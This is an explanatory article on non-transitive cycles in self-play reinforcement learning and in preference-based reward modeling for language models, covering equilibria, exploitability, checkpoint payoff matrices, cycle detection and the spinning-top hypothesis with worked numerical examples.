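# Non-transitive cycles in self-play training and the methods used against them

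## Self-play and the problem of cycles

Self-play is a way of training an agent, typically a neural network, by having it play a game against copies of itself, usually the latest one. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earn more. In a competitive game, self-play supplies an opponent at roughly the right level throughout training. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon used it in 1992, and AlphaZero later used it to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Researchers now also use self-play to train language models on strategic games, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes.

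In self-play, an agent can beat its previous version at every update and still end up no stronger than it began, because strategies can beat one another in a cycle. The human judgments of written answers that language models learn from can form the same kind of cycle.

### Payoffs, mixtures and equilibria

Most of the theory concerns symmetric zero-sum games. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses, and symmetric if both players choose from the same strategies and swapping seats only swaps their results. A single game of chess is not symmetric because White moves first, but a match in which each side plays both colors is. A strategy, which reinforcement learning researchers usually call a "policy", is a complete rule for playing, and a trained agent counts as one strategy.

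Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, score a pair of agents by the probability that the first beats the second, minus one half. A score of zero is then a tie, and reversing the pair flips the sign. A payoff matrix lists these scores for every strategy against every other. For rock-paper-scissors, with a draw worth half a win, it looks like this (each entry is the score of the row against the column):

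| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| Paper | +½ | 0 | −½ |
| Scissors | −½ | +½ | 0 |

A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as always showing rock. A mixed strategy gives each pure strategy a probability, as when a player rolls a die to decide. A best response to an opponent is a strategy that scores highest against that opponent, as paper does against a player who always shows rock. A mixed strategy's score against any opponent is the weighted average of its pure strategies' scores, so at least one pure strategy is always a best response. Testing a mixed strategy therefore only requires trying each pure strategy against it.

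In a symmetric zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy or mixture of strategies that no opponent beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Schmid's reason for wanting an equilibrium strategy is that a player who uses one and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee only protects against losing. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the one-third mixture ties on average, while paper would win every round. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the person who plays it.

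Exploitability measures the distance from that guarantee. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as the average return of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. In a symmetric game this is just the score of the best response:

exploitability(p) = the largest score that any strategy q achieves against p.

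Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Always playing rock has an exploitability of ½, the maximum, as does always playing paper or always playing scissors. Some learning algorithms can only output deterministic policies, and Rudolph and colleagues point out that such an algorithm is always maximally exploitable in this game.

### Self-play on rock-paper-scissors

Self-play freezes the current agent, trains a new agent until it beats the frozen one, then freezes the new agent and repeats. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the first agent always plays rock. Training against it produces an agent that always plays paper and wins every game. Training against that agent produces one that always plays scissors and again wins every game. The third round produces an agent that always plays rock, just like the first.

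After three updates, the agent is back to its first strategy, even though each new version beat the previous one every time. Judged only by those win rates, training would seem to be going perfectly, but exploitability has stayed at ½ throughout. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses the same example and attributes the cycle to forgetting. As the agent learns to beat its current self, it loses the ability to beat an older version.

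The loop assumes that if a new agent beats the latest one, it also beats every earlier agent. Users of the loop seldom state this assumption, but Balduzzi and colleagues do. It holds in transitive games, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. For example, suppose every agent has a hidden rating and the higher-rated agent always has the better chance of winning. An agent that beats the latest one then has a higher rating than it, and so a higher rating than all its predecessors. Elo ratings in chess work on this principle.

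In such games, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent. Once an agent wins nearly every game against that opponent, small improvements hardly change the win rate, and the learning signal fades. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent and improves along with it, so the games stay close.

Rock-paper-scissors has no hidden rating, because its three strategies form a cycle, a set in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Balduzzi and colleagues expect cycles above all where players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, as in poker and StarCraft. (Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, and one can split a game mathematically into the two parts.)

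The agent in the toy example swings from all rock to all paper in one update, but real training moves in smaller steps. Policy gradient methods, which nudge the probabilities of actions up or down according to the reward, can also represent a mixture such as one third each. Even so, Rudolph and colleagues write that the learning dynamics of these methods in these games generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of settling at an equilibrium.

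How often cycles do harm in practice is less clear than the toy example suggests. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the programming game Core War. They counted cycles among triplets of programs and found 77% fewer when each new program had to face past opponents. Older opponents did not help in the card game Big 2. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent that trained against its current self won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, while one that trained against saved older versions won 40.6%. The paper's explanation is that the old versions made mistakes the agent already knew how to punish, which wasted part of a limited training budget. However, the test used only three scripted opponents, so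 it would miss any weakness that none of them could exploit. Rudolph and colleagues did measure exploitability, over 7,000 training runs in all. Several methods designed to escape cycles failed to outperform well-tuned policy gradients that included a reward for randomness, so fairly simple variants of self-play often avoid the complete failure that can occur with the plain version.

### A cycle with uneven odds

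Rock-paper-scissors is too symmetrical to show everything that matters. Take three options instead. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The options could be agents in a game or three answers to the same question, with "beats" meaning that a randomly chosen judge prefers one to the other. As win rates of the row against the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
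| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Self-play that starts at A moves to C, then to B, then back to A. The successive winning rates are 60%, 80% and 80%.

To find the equilibrium, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options. A mixture that plays against itself scores exactly zero, and that zero is the weighted average of what its parts score against it. At an equilibrium no part may score above zero. Then no part in use can score below zero either, or the average would be negative. Every option in use must therefore tie. All three have to be in use here: of any two options one beats the other, so a mixture of two collapses onto the winner, and the third option beats that. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives three conditions:

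- A ties: 0.3b − 0.1c = 0, so c = 3b.
- B ties: −0.3a + 0.3c = 0, so a = c.
- C ties: 0.1a − 0.3b = 0, so a = 3b.

The probabilities must add up to one, so 7b = 1. The equilibrium is A with probability 3/7, B with 1/7 and C with 3/7.

The check uses the win rates themselves:

- A against the mixture: (3 × 50% + 1 × 80% + 3 × 40%) / 7 = 350% / 7 = 50%.
- B against the mixture: (3 × 20% + 1 × 50% + 3 × 80%) / 7 = 350% / 7 = 50%.
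- C against the mixture: (3 × 60% + 1 × 20% + 3 × 50%) / 7 = 350% / 7 = 50%.

These weights do not follow the options' average win rates. Against the other two options, A wins 60% on average, B 50% and C 40%, yet C gets as large a share as A and three times the share of B. C is included because it is the only option that beats A. In a three-way cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two, and B's share is small because the match between A and C is close.

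The uneven odds also make some mistakes less exploitable than others. Always playing B or always playing C has an exploitability of 0.3, since an opponent can win 80% of the time. Always playing A has an exploitability of only 0.1. An even split between the three does slightly better, at about 0.07, because the best response, A, wins roughly 57% of the time against it. An agent stuck at A is only mildly exploitable, and whether removing that 0.1 justifies a more complicated training method depends on the application.

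### Learning from comparisons

Language models meet this structure in the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which was better, and trained an agent on a reward function they had fitted to the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. Hired labelers first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then compared outputs of the model, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored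 highly. The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a single number r(y) and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring option more likely to be preferred. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings, where the difference in points estimates the chance that one chess player beats another.

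Bradley–Terry makes the same hidden assumption, that preferences are transitive. A response wins more than half its comparisons with another only if its score is higher, so three responses cannot each beat the next in a cycle. The formula also determines how often A must beat C. If A beats B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and likewise for B over C. The odds multiply, so A would have to beat C at 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. In the example, A beats C 40% of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that more elaborate reward models, which score several qualities and add up the scores, have the same limitation because they also produce a single number. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

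The assumption can fail even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use three such people to show that averaged preferences can form a cycle in which two thirds of people prefer each answer to the next. A single person can also produce a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one pair and brevity in another.

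Fitting Bradley–Terry to a cycle raises no error. In the 80/80/60 example, with equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores imply that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 63%. The first two rates are much too low, and the third has the wrong winner. A language model that maximizes these scores without any other constraint always answers A, although judges prefer C to A 60% of the time.

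## Detecting cycles during training

People usually monitor a self-play run by plotting the new agent's win rate against the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent from earlier in training) and an Elo rating computed from such matches. Neither curve reveals a cycle, and the Elo rating can rise without limit while the agent cycles through the same strategies.

In the cycle with uneven odds, self-play moves from A to C to B and back to A, with win rates of 60%, 80% and 80%. On the Elo scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of 70 points and an 80% win rate is a lead of 241. If each checkpoint plays only its predecessor, these leads add up, and the fourth checkpoint is rated 552 points above the first. That lead implies a 96% win rate, but both checkpoints are A, so they would tie.

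Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that unless the true win rates fit Elo's formula exactly, the final ratings depend on who plays whom, however many games the players complete. For any fixed schedule that connects all the players, the ratings still settle around a single set of values, so they look stable and show no sign of a problem.

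A round robin, in which every agent plays every other equally often, stops ratings from climbing as agents cycle, but a single rating per agent still cannot represent a cycle. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) fitted Elo ratings to seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. An AlphaGo version with a value network, which judges positions, beat one with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. The Elo ratings implied the wrong winner in two of these three matchups. Ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool, because adding many copies of an agent raises the rating of any agent that beats it.

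### The checkpoint payoff matrix

The remedy is to keep old checkpoints and play each against every other. Researchers who evolve competing populations have long done this. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes the "master tournament", proposed by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in 1998, which tests the best individual of each generation against the best competitors of all generations, including later ones. The full table of results is worth keeping because win totals can mislead. In an example from *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents ranks above one that beats 498, even if the second strategy beats the first.

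For the first six checkpoints of the uneven cycle, the win rates of the row against the column are:

| | 1 (A) | 2 (C) | 3 (B) | 4 (A) | 5 (C) | 6 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 50% | 40% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 2 (C) | 60% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 (B) | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 (A) | 50% | 40% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 5 (C) | 60% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
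| 6 (B) | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Entries to the left of the diagonal are results against older checkpoints, and in a healthy run they are all above 50%. Here the entries one step left of the diagonal are all wins, which is what the usual win-rate curve shows, but the entries two steps left are all losses. A regular cycle therefore appears as diagonal stripes.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) computed such matrices for several training schemes on a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors. A match lasts ten rounds, the agent remembers the last three, and the player with the higher total score wins. The researchers trained a network with PPO, a common policy gradient method, for 12,800 matches per scheme. They saved 100 checkpoints from each run and played 30 games for each entry of the matrix.

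In "naive" self-play, where the agent trains only against its latest copy, each checkpoint beat the ones just before it, but almost all of them alternated between winning and losing against the rest of the run. Drawing opponents evenly from the whole history came close to the ideal pattern. When opponents came only from the later half of the history, the agent beat them but lost to the checkpoints just outside that half.

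Drawing opponents with equal probability from the stored checkpoints still means that early checkpoints are used more often, because they are available for longer. Hernandez and colleagues tried to correct this by favoring recent checkpoints, but the cycle came back. They also tested policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains new agents against a chosen mixture of stored ones. Its checkpoints mostly improved over time, but those after the 37th lost to checkpoints 20 to 26.

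The matrices come from a toy game and from one run per scheme, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative. But they also plotted how the agents' behavior changed during training for two network architectures, and saw the same cycling under naive self-play and under the scheme that favored recent opponents.

### Splitting the matrix into two parts

Stripes are easy to spot in a small table, but comparing runs takes a number. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2019 that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. Write φ(v, w) for the score of agent v against agent w. In the theorem, a game is transitive if some rating function f gives

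φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

This definition of "transitive" is stricter than the ordinary one, because the ratings must reproduce the size of each win as well as the winner. A game is cyclic if every agent's average score against the whole pool is zero, so that its wins and losses cancel out.

To prove this, let f(v) be the average score of agent v against all agents, and subtract f(v) − f(w) from v's score against each agent w. The average of f over all agents is zero because one agent's win is another's loss. The remaining scores therefore average zero for each agent, which makes them cyclic.

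For a finite set of agents, Balduzzi and colleagues had given the recipe in 2018. Each agent's rating is the mean of its row in the payoff matrix, counting the zero against itself. Rating differences make up the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. In the uneven cycle, with scores equal to win probability minus one half, the ratings are:

- A: (0 + 0.3 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.067
- B: (−0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0
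- C: (0.1 − 0.3 + 0) / 3 = −0.067

| Match | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.233 |
| B against C | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.233 |
| C against A | 0.100 | −0.133 | 0.233 |

The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole. The squared scores sum to 0.19 and the squared cyclic parts to 0.163, so the game is about 86% cyclic. (The inner product printed in the appendix of the 2019 paper is zero for any two games. The one to use multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products.)

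The same calculation on log-odds gives 84%. The advantage of log-odds is that Elo ratings fit them perfectly if and only if the cyclic part is zero. The drawback is that they are infinite for win rates of 0% or 100%, which are common when each pair plays only a few games.

A large cyclic part does not prove a cycle exists. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies games with a clear order of strength whose win rates do not fit any set of ratings. Suppose the first of three players beats both others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. There is no cycle, yet the cyclic part makes up about a third of the squared size. Ranking the players by row mean also puts the second above the first, and Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can misrank players in the same way.

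### Counting three-cycles

A direct check is to count the triples of agents that form a cycle, as Kumar and colleagues did for their Core War programs. If there are no ties, nobody has to inspect the triples one by one. Every triple that is not a cycle contains exactly one agent that beats both others, and an agent with w winning matchups plays that role in w(w − 1)/2 triples. For n agents, therefore,

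three-cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all agents.

Longer cycles do not need a separate search, because each contains a three-cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a three-cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The count ignores margins, so a cycle of 51% win rates counts as much as one of 99%. It is best to report the count with the cyclic share, which depends on margins.

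### The disc game

The simplest game with a continuous range of agents and no transitive part is the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as a test case. An agent is a point in a disc, and its score is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This is the product of the two agents' distances from the center and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats any agent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to any agent less than half a turn clockwise. An agent at the center ties with every other agent and is the equilibrium. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and their winning margins grow with the circle's radius.

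The best response to any agent not at the center lies on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from that agent. Self-play with exact best responses therefore returns to the same point every four updates. Small gradient steps also fail to reach the equilibrium. Each step moves the agent at right angles to its position, so it spirals outward, away from the equilibrium, until it reaches the rim.

Bertrand and colleagues use the disc game to check for cycles. They give each player two coordinates, chosen so that the disc game formula, converted from log-odds to probabilities, best predicts the observed win rates, and then plot the players. If all the points lie on one side of some line through the center, the fitted game is fully transitive. If the points surround the center, all the players belong to one big cycle. They prove that one of these two cases always holds, apart from borderline cases.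 A real payoff matrix is a sum of several disc games, of which at most one is transitive, so a plot of the largest can leave out smaller cycles.

### Comparing whole populations

In a cyclic game, asking whether one agent is stronger than another has little meaning, but one can still compare populations. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine two populations P and Q playing a larger game, in which each side chooses a member, or a mixture of members, to play for it. Relative population performance is P's score when both sides choose according to a Nash equilibrium:

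v(P, Q) = the sum of pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j) over all members i of P and j of Q,

where p and q are the equilibrium mixtures. If there are several equilibria, all of them give the same value. If the agents fit Elo ratings, the measure simply compares the best agent in each population. Adding agents to a population never lowers its score.

In the uneven cycle, take all three strategies as the opposing population. The first checkpoint alone scores −0.1, because the other side picks C. The first two together score −0.043, and the first three score zero. From then on the value stays at zero, correctly showing that further checkpoints add nothing. (A related method, Nash clustering, uses equilibria to sort a population into layers of similar strength.)

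However, the measure describes the stored population, not the final agent. When Hernandez and colleagues compared naive self-play with the other schemes, the differences shrank towards zero, and naive self-play came out slightly ahead of PSRO and of training against the full history. They suggest that naive self-play quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, which a population can mix to form almost any strategy in this game. Its latest agent still lost to many of its predecessors.

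A simple check on the latest agent is the highest score that any stored checkpoint achieves against it. This score is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a better opponent may exist outside the store. In the uneven cycle, once the store contains all three strategies, the scores for successive agents are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and so on, with no downward trend.

### Noise, cost and missing opponents

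Chance results look much like cycles. If all agents are equally strong and luck decides every matchup, a quarter of all triples will be three-cycles on average. The decomposition is even more sensitive to noise. A matrix of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries, and ratings can absorb only n − 1 dimensions of the noise, so on average a fraction (n − 2)/n of it ends up in the cyclic part, or 98% for 100 checkpoints.

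Detecting cycles reliably requires many games per pair. With 30 games, an agent that truly wins 60% of the time will lose the majority about one time in ten. Bertrand and colleagues analyzed more than 4.7 million online games between strong chess players, and their plot became fully transitive only when they kept only pairs with more than 80 games. This filter also changes which players remain, so noise may not explain the whole difference. In simulations with three players, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair before their measure of intransitivity settled close to its true value, although a rough indication came much sooner.

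Noise in match results can create false cycles. One safeguard is to play the matches in two independent batches and compute the cyclic part of the results from each. Multiplying the two cyclic parts entry by entry and summing the products estimates the squared size of the true cyclic part, because the noise cancels on average. Noisy labels create the same kind of false cycle in human preference data.

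The matrix already requires many games because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, and playing more games per pair multiplies that total. A hundred checkpoints form 4,950 pairs. At 30 games per pair, the matrix takes 148,500 games, more than eleven times the 12,800 matches that each agent in the rock-paper-scissors comparison trained on. At 1,000 games per pair, it takes almost five million.

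Filling in missing matrix entries with Elo predictions would require fewer games but erase the cycles. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), which analyzes how many games an accurate matrix requires under Elo, warns that Elo has no predictive power in games like rock-paper-scissors.

Keeping fewer checkpoints is safer. Twenty checkpoints form only 190 pairs, but the checkpoints should be unevenly spaced, because saving every third one in the uneven cycle would store A each time, and the matrix would show a row of ties that looks like a plateau. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* describes the dominance tournament, which also takes little compute. It keeps a list of dominant strategies and adds a new strategy only if that strategy beats every other one on the list. In the uneven cycle, the list stops at A and C, because B loses to A. If the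 list stops growing while each checkpoint still beats the last, the run is probably cycling.

Even a perfect matrix covers only the agents in it. After the first update of the uneven cycle, the store holds A and C, and A looks obsolete because C beats it. It becomes clear that A is still needed only when B appears. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems dominated could always belong to a cycle that is only partly visible.

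Testing against outside opponents reduces this risk. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) recommends using opponents from a separate run of the same experiment as a kind of validation set. Kumar and colleagues tested their programs on 294 human-written ones. Collectively, the programs evolved against a single opponent could beat or match 283 of them, but a typical one beat only about 28%. A more demanding test is to train a new adversary against the finished agent.

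## How much of a real game is cyclic

Rock-paper-scissors has three strategies, which form a single cycle. Chess and Go have too many strategies to list, and the amount of cycling a training run encounters depends on which of them it passes through. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) hypothesizes that the strategies in such games form the shape of a spinning top, with a narrow base, a wide middle and a narrow tip. Height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of about that strength.

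Intuitively, mediocre players can have many different styles that beat one another in circles, while near-perfect play leaves little room for style. The base is narrow because losing to everyone is also difficult, since it requires losing even to players who are trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues call games with this shape "Games of Skill" and expect it in games that people play for enjoyment, but not in every game that theorists study.

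If they are right, an agent in self-play runs into most of its cycles halfway up, and needs the most varied opponents there.

### Long cycles built from signals

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games contain extremely long cycles. Their proof constructs strategies that use their opening moves as a code. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through the choice of moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. With n bits a player can send 2ⁿ different messages, so up to 2ⁿ strategies can each have their own number. Now write down any table that gives a result for every pair of strategies. The strategies play as follows:

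1. Each strategy spells out its own number in its opening moves.
2. It reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. It looks up the result for that pair in the table.
4. Both play on to that result, and the designated loser loses on purpose.

Tic-Tac-Toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2 to the power of 5.58 is about 47.8, every 47-by-47 table of wins, draws and losses matches the results of some set of 47 Tic-Tac-Toe strategies. One such table is a cycle in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first.

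For Go on the full board, the theorem gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. To see why the number is so large, suppose each player gets half the board (180 points) and the center point stays empty. The players can fill their halves in any order without capturing anything. There are 180! possible orders, or about 2¹⁰⁹⁴, and the designated loser can then resign.

Nobody would play like this, because a competent opponent who ignored the code would easily beat someone who spends 180 moves filling in half the board. The theorem proves that the cycles exist, but training may never come near them. In the reviews that the NeurIPS conference published with the paper (2020), one reviewer argued that the construction works in almost any sequential game, even one with random results at the end, so it cannot explain what sets enjoyable games apart. The reviewer also noted that the paper has no theory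 of how cycle length changes with strength, although the spinning top is a claim about that relationship.

The same reviewer did find a useful intuition in the proof. Against a deterministic opponent, an agent learns to win only along the lines of play that the opponent allows. A series of such agents could face an enormous number of opponents without improving in general, and a training method might have to store a great many of them to escape the cycle.

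### Layers and population size

Czarnecki and colleagues define a layered game to connect the shape to training. Each strategy belongs to one layer and beats every strategy in the layers below, so cycles can exist only within a layer. From bottom to top, the layers grow and then shrink.

Suppose the population, the stored set of agents that serve as training opponents, contains every strategy in a layer. A new agent that beats the whole population must then come from a higher layer, which is real progress. It cannot belong to the same layer, because it would already be in the population and would have to beat itself, and it cannot belong to a lower layer, because strategies there lose to every strategy in this one. If the population contains only part of the layer, a missing member may beat every stored agent, and training then adds an agent without reaching a higher layer.

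A complete layer is enough, but it is more than necessary. If there are no ties, some member of the layer beats at least half of the others. That member can be stored, everything it beats set aside, and the process repeated with the rest. For a layer of 1,000 strategies, this takes at most nine steps, after which every strategy in the layer is either in the store or loses to something in it. Nine well-chosen opponents can therefore replace the full thousand, but choosing them requires knowing the layer.

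Real games do not divide so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues use Nash clustering to approximate the layers:

1. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix.
2. Put every agent that has a positive probability in it into the first cluster.
3. Remove these agents and repeat with the rest until none remain.

When a matrix has several equilibria, *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to Xiangqi (Chinese chess), uses the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly, so the result is unique. The size of each cluster measures the width of the spinning top at that level. For example, every cluster contains one agent in a purely transitive game without ties, while rock-paper-scissors has a single cluster of three.

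In the cycle with uneven odds, the equilibrium is A with probability 3/7, B with 1/7 and C with 3/7. A fourth agent, D, that wins 30% of its games against each of A and C but 90% against B would win (3 × 30% + 90% + 3 × 30%) / 7, or about 39%, against this mixture. The first cluster is therefore still A, B and C, and D forms the second cluster alone, even though it usually beats B. Unlike a layer, a higher cluster guarantees only that its mixture does not lose on average to the agents below it.

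This weaker property still supports the argument about training. No agent in a cluster or below it beats that cluster's equilibrium mixture on average, so a new agent that beats every member of the cluster must come from a higher cluster. However, such an agent may not exist, and an agent that beats the stored opponents only on average may not come from a higher cluster.

### Experiments with sampled agents

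Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on nine real games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Go on small boards. They generated about 2,000 agents per game and reduced them to about 1,000. Most were search programs. Some used alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and others used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by simulating continuations. They varied the search depth and the number of simulations to produce agents of different strengths. They also included alpha-beta agents that tried to lose, since ordinary players would hardly reach the base of the spinning top. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training.

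In all nine games, the Nash clusters were largest in the middle and smaller at both ends. Even in small-board Go, the strongest cluster contained more than one agent, so the strongest players still needed some variety. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute this partly to the symmetries of the games. One reviewer found the fit very tight for Quoridor, a game of building walls, and poor for AlphaStar.

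They then simulated training with populations of different sizes. At each step, they replaced the oldest agent with one that beat the current population on average. In most of the real games, populations below a critical size cycled, while larger ones mostly converged on the strongest agents. The new agents came from the existing payoff matrix, so the experiment gives little evidence of how hard it would be for a neural network to find them.

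Three artificial games behaved differently:

- In a purely transitive game that follows Elo's formula, plain self-play is enough.
- In the disc game, which has no transitive part, no population size stopped the cycling.
- Blotto, in which two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, also lacks the spinning-top shape. Another division of the troops can beat any fixed one.

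One of the three reviewers thought the hypothesis could influence how researchers think about games, but the other two doubted that the shape means much. One of them asked whether a random table of winners would produce the same bell curve. A random table would also produce a bell curve, but a much narrower one. If coin flips decided every match among 1,000 agents, nearly all of them would beat between 45% and 55% of the others, whereas agents built with different search depths range from very weak to very strong. But an appendix to the paper shows that random games with both a skill component and a cyclic component also look like spinning tops. The shape may therefore show little more than that a game has both components. If so, the critical population size is the more informative result.

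The other objected to treating search depth as skill, since a strong human player does not necessarily look further ahead than a beginner. The objection also matters for training, because a thousand variants of two search algorithms may share weaknesses that a differently trained agent would exploit, and the measured clusters would then be too small.

### Evidence from human games

Using games between humans avoids the reliance on search programs. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected over one billion games from the chess sites Lichess and FICS. They divided players into rating bands, sampled games between the bands and treated each band as one strategy in a payoff matrix. Nash clusters and counts of three-cycles both showed the spinning-top shape. Players also had a harder time improving at ratings with more cycling. However, Sanjaya, Wang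 and Yang did not follow individual players over time, which they suggest a later study should do.

Li and colleagues did the same with more than 10,000 Xiangqi games from an online platform. Clusters were largest at mid-range ratings, and three-cycles were most common among bands with average win rates between 40% and 60%.

One weakness of the method is that each band contains players of every style, so averaging their results can hide a cycle between styles. Another is that when two bands had no games against each other, both studies filled the gap with the result that Elo ratings predict. These entries are transitive by construction, so if gaps are most common at the extremes, where there are few players, they would help to narrow the spinning top at both ends.

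Noise is a particular concern for the Xiangqi data. With 50 bands, 10,000 games would average about eight per pair, and neighboring bands are so evenly matched that a few lucky wins can reverse the result. Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style program, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% from at least 100 games per pair. Two equal players would produce at least 54 wins in 100 games about one time in four, so the checkpoints in the 54% pairing could easily be equally strong. The paper's description of which checkpoint beat which is also inconsistent.

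Using Elo as the vertical axis is also a problem, because in a game with cycles the ratings depend on who plays whom. Online platforms tend to pair players with similar ratings, and Hamilton and colleagues note that when pairings depend on ratings, the ratings may not converge.

Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the spinning-top paper, avoided both the bands and the Elo axis by fitting the disc game to individual players. As the previous section described, their results for strong chess players were fully transitive once each pair had enough games. This does not contradict the hypothesis, because the games were between players rated at least 2400 and players rated at least 2200, who are in the upper part of the top, where cycles should be rare.

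Bertrand and colleagues also analyzed 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games among about 20,000 players. The largest component again looked mostly transitive, but less so than in chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. They ignored each player's choice of faction, which could hide cycles between the game's three factions. When they applied the method to the original payoff matrices, they found Go and AlphaStar mostly transitive.

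### How similar agents hide cycles

Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, offer another reason why real competitions look transitive. If the agents are similar and small changes in an agent have small effects on its results, a rating system fits their results closely, however cyclic the game is as a whole.

The disc game shows how this works. Take a group of agents close to some point z, so that each agent is z plus a small displacement. For two agents with displacements a and b, the score is

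φ(z + a, z + b) = φ(a, z) − φ(b, z) + φ(a, b).

The first two terms together are the difference between two ratings. The last term causes the cycles, but it contains two small displacements, while each rating term contains only one. Halving the agents' distances from z therefore halves the rating differences and quarters the cyclic term. As a result, a tournament among very similar agents looks almost perfectly transitive, even in the disc game, which has no transitive part.

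The center of the disc is an exception. If z is the center, both rating terms are zero and only the cyclic term remains. Cebra and Strang prove the general version. Away from an equilibrium, the squared size of the transitive part shrinks with the square of the group's spread, while the squared size of the cyclic part shrinks with at least the fourth power. Around an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, both can shrink with the fourth power, so cycles can keep their share however similar the agents become. This fits poorly with a simple narrow tip, although the margins of these cycles also become very small.

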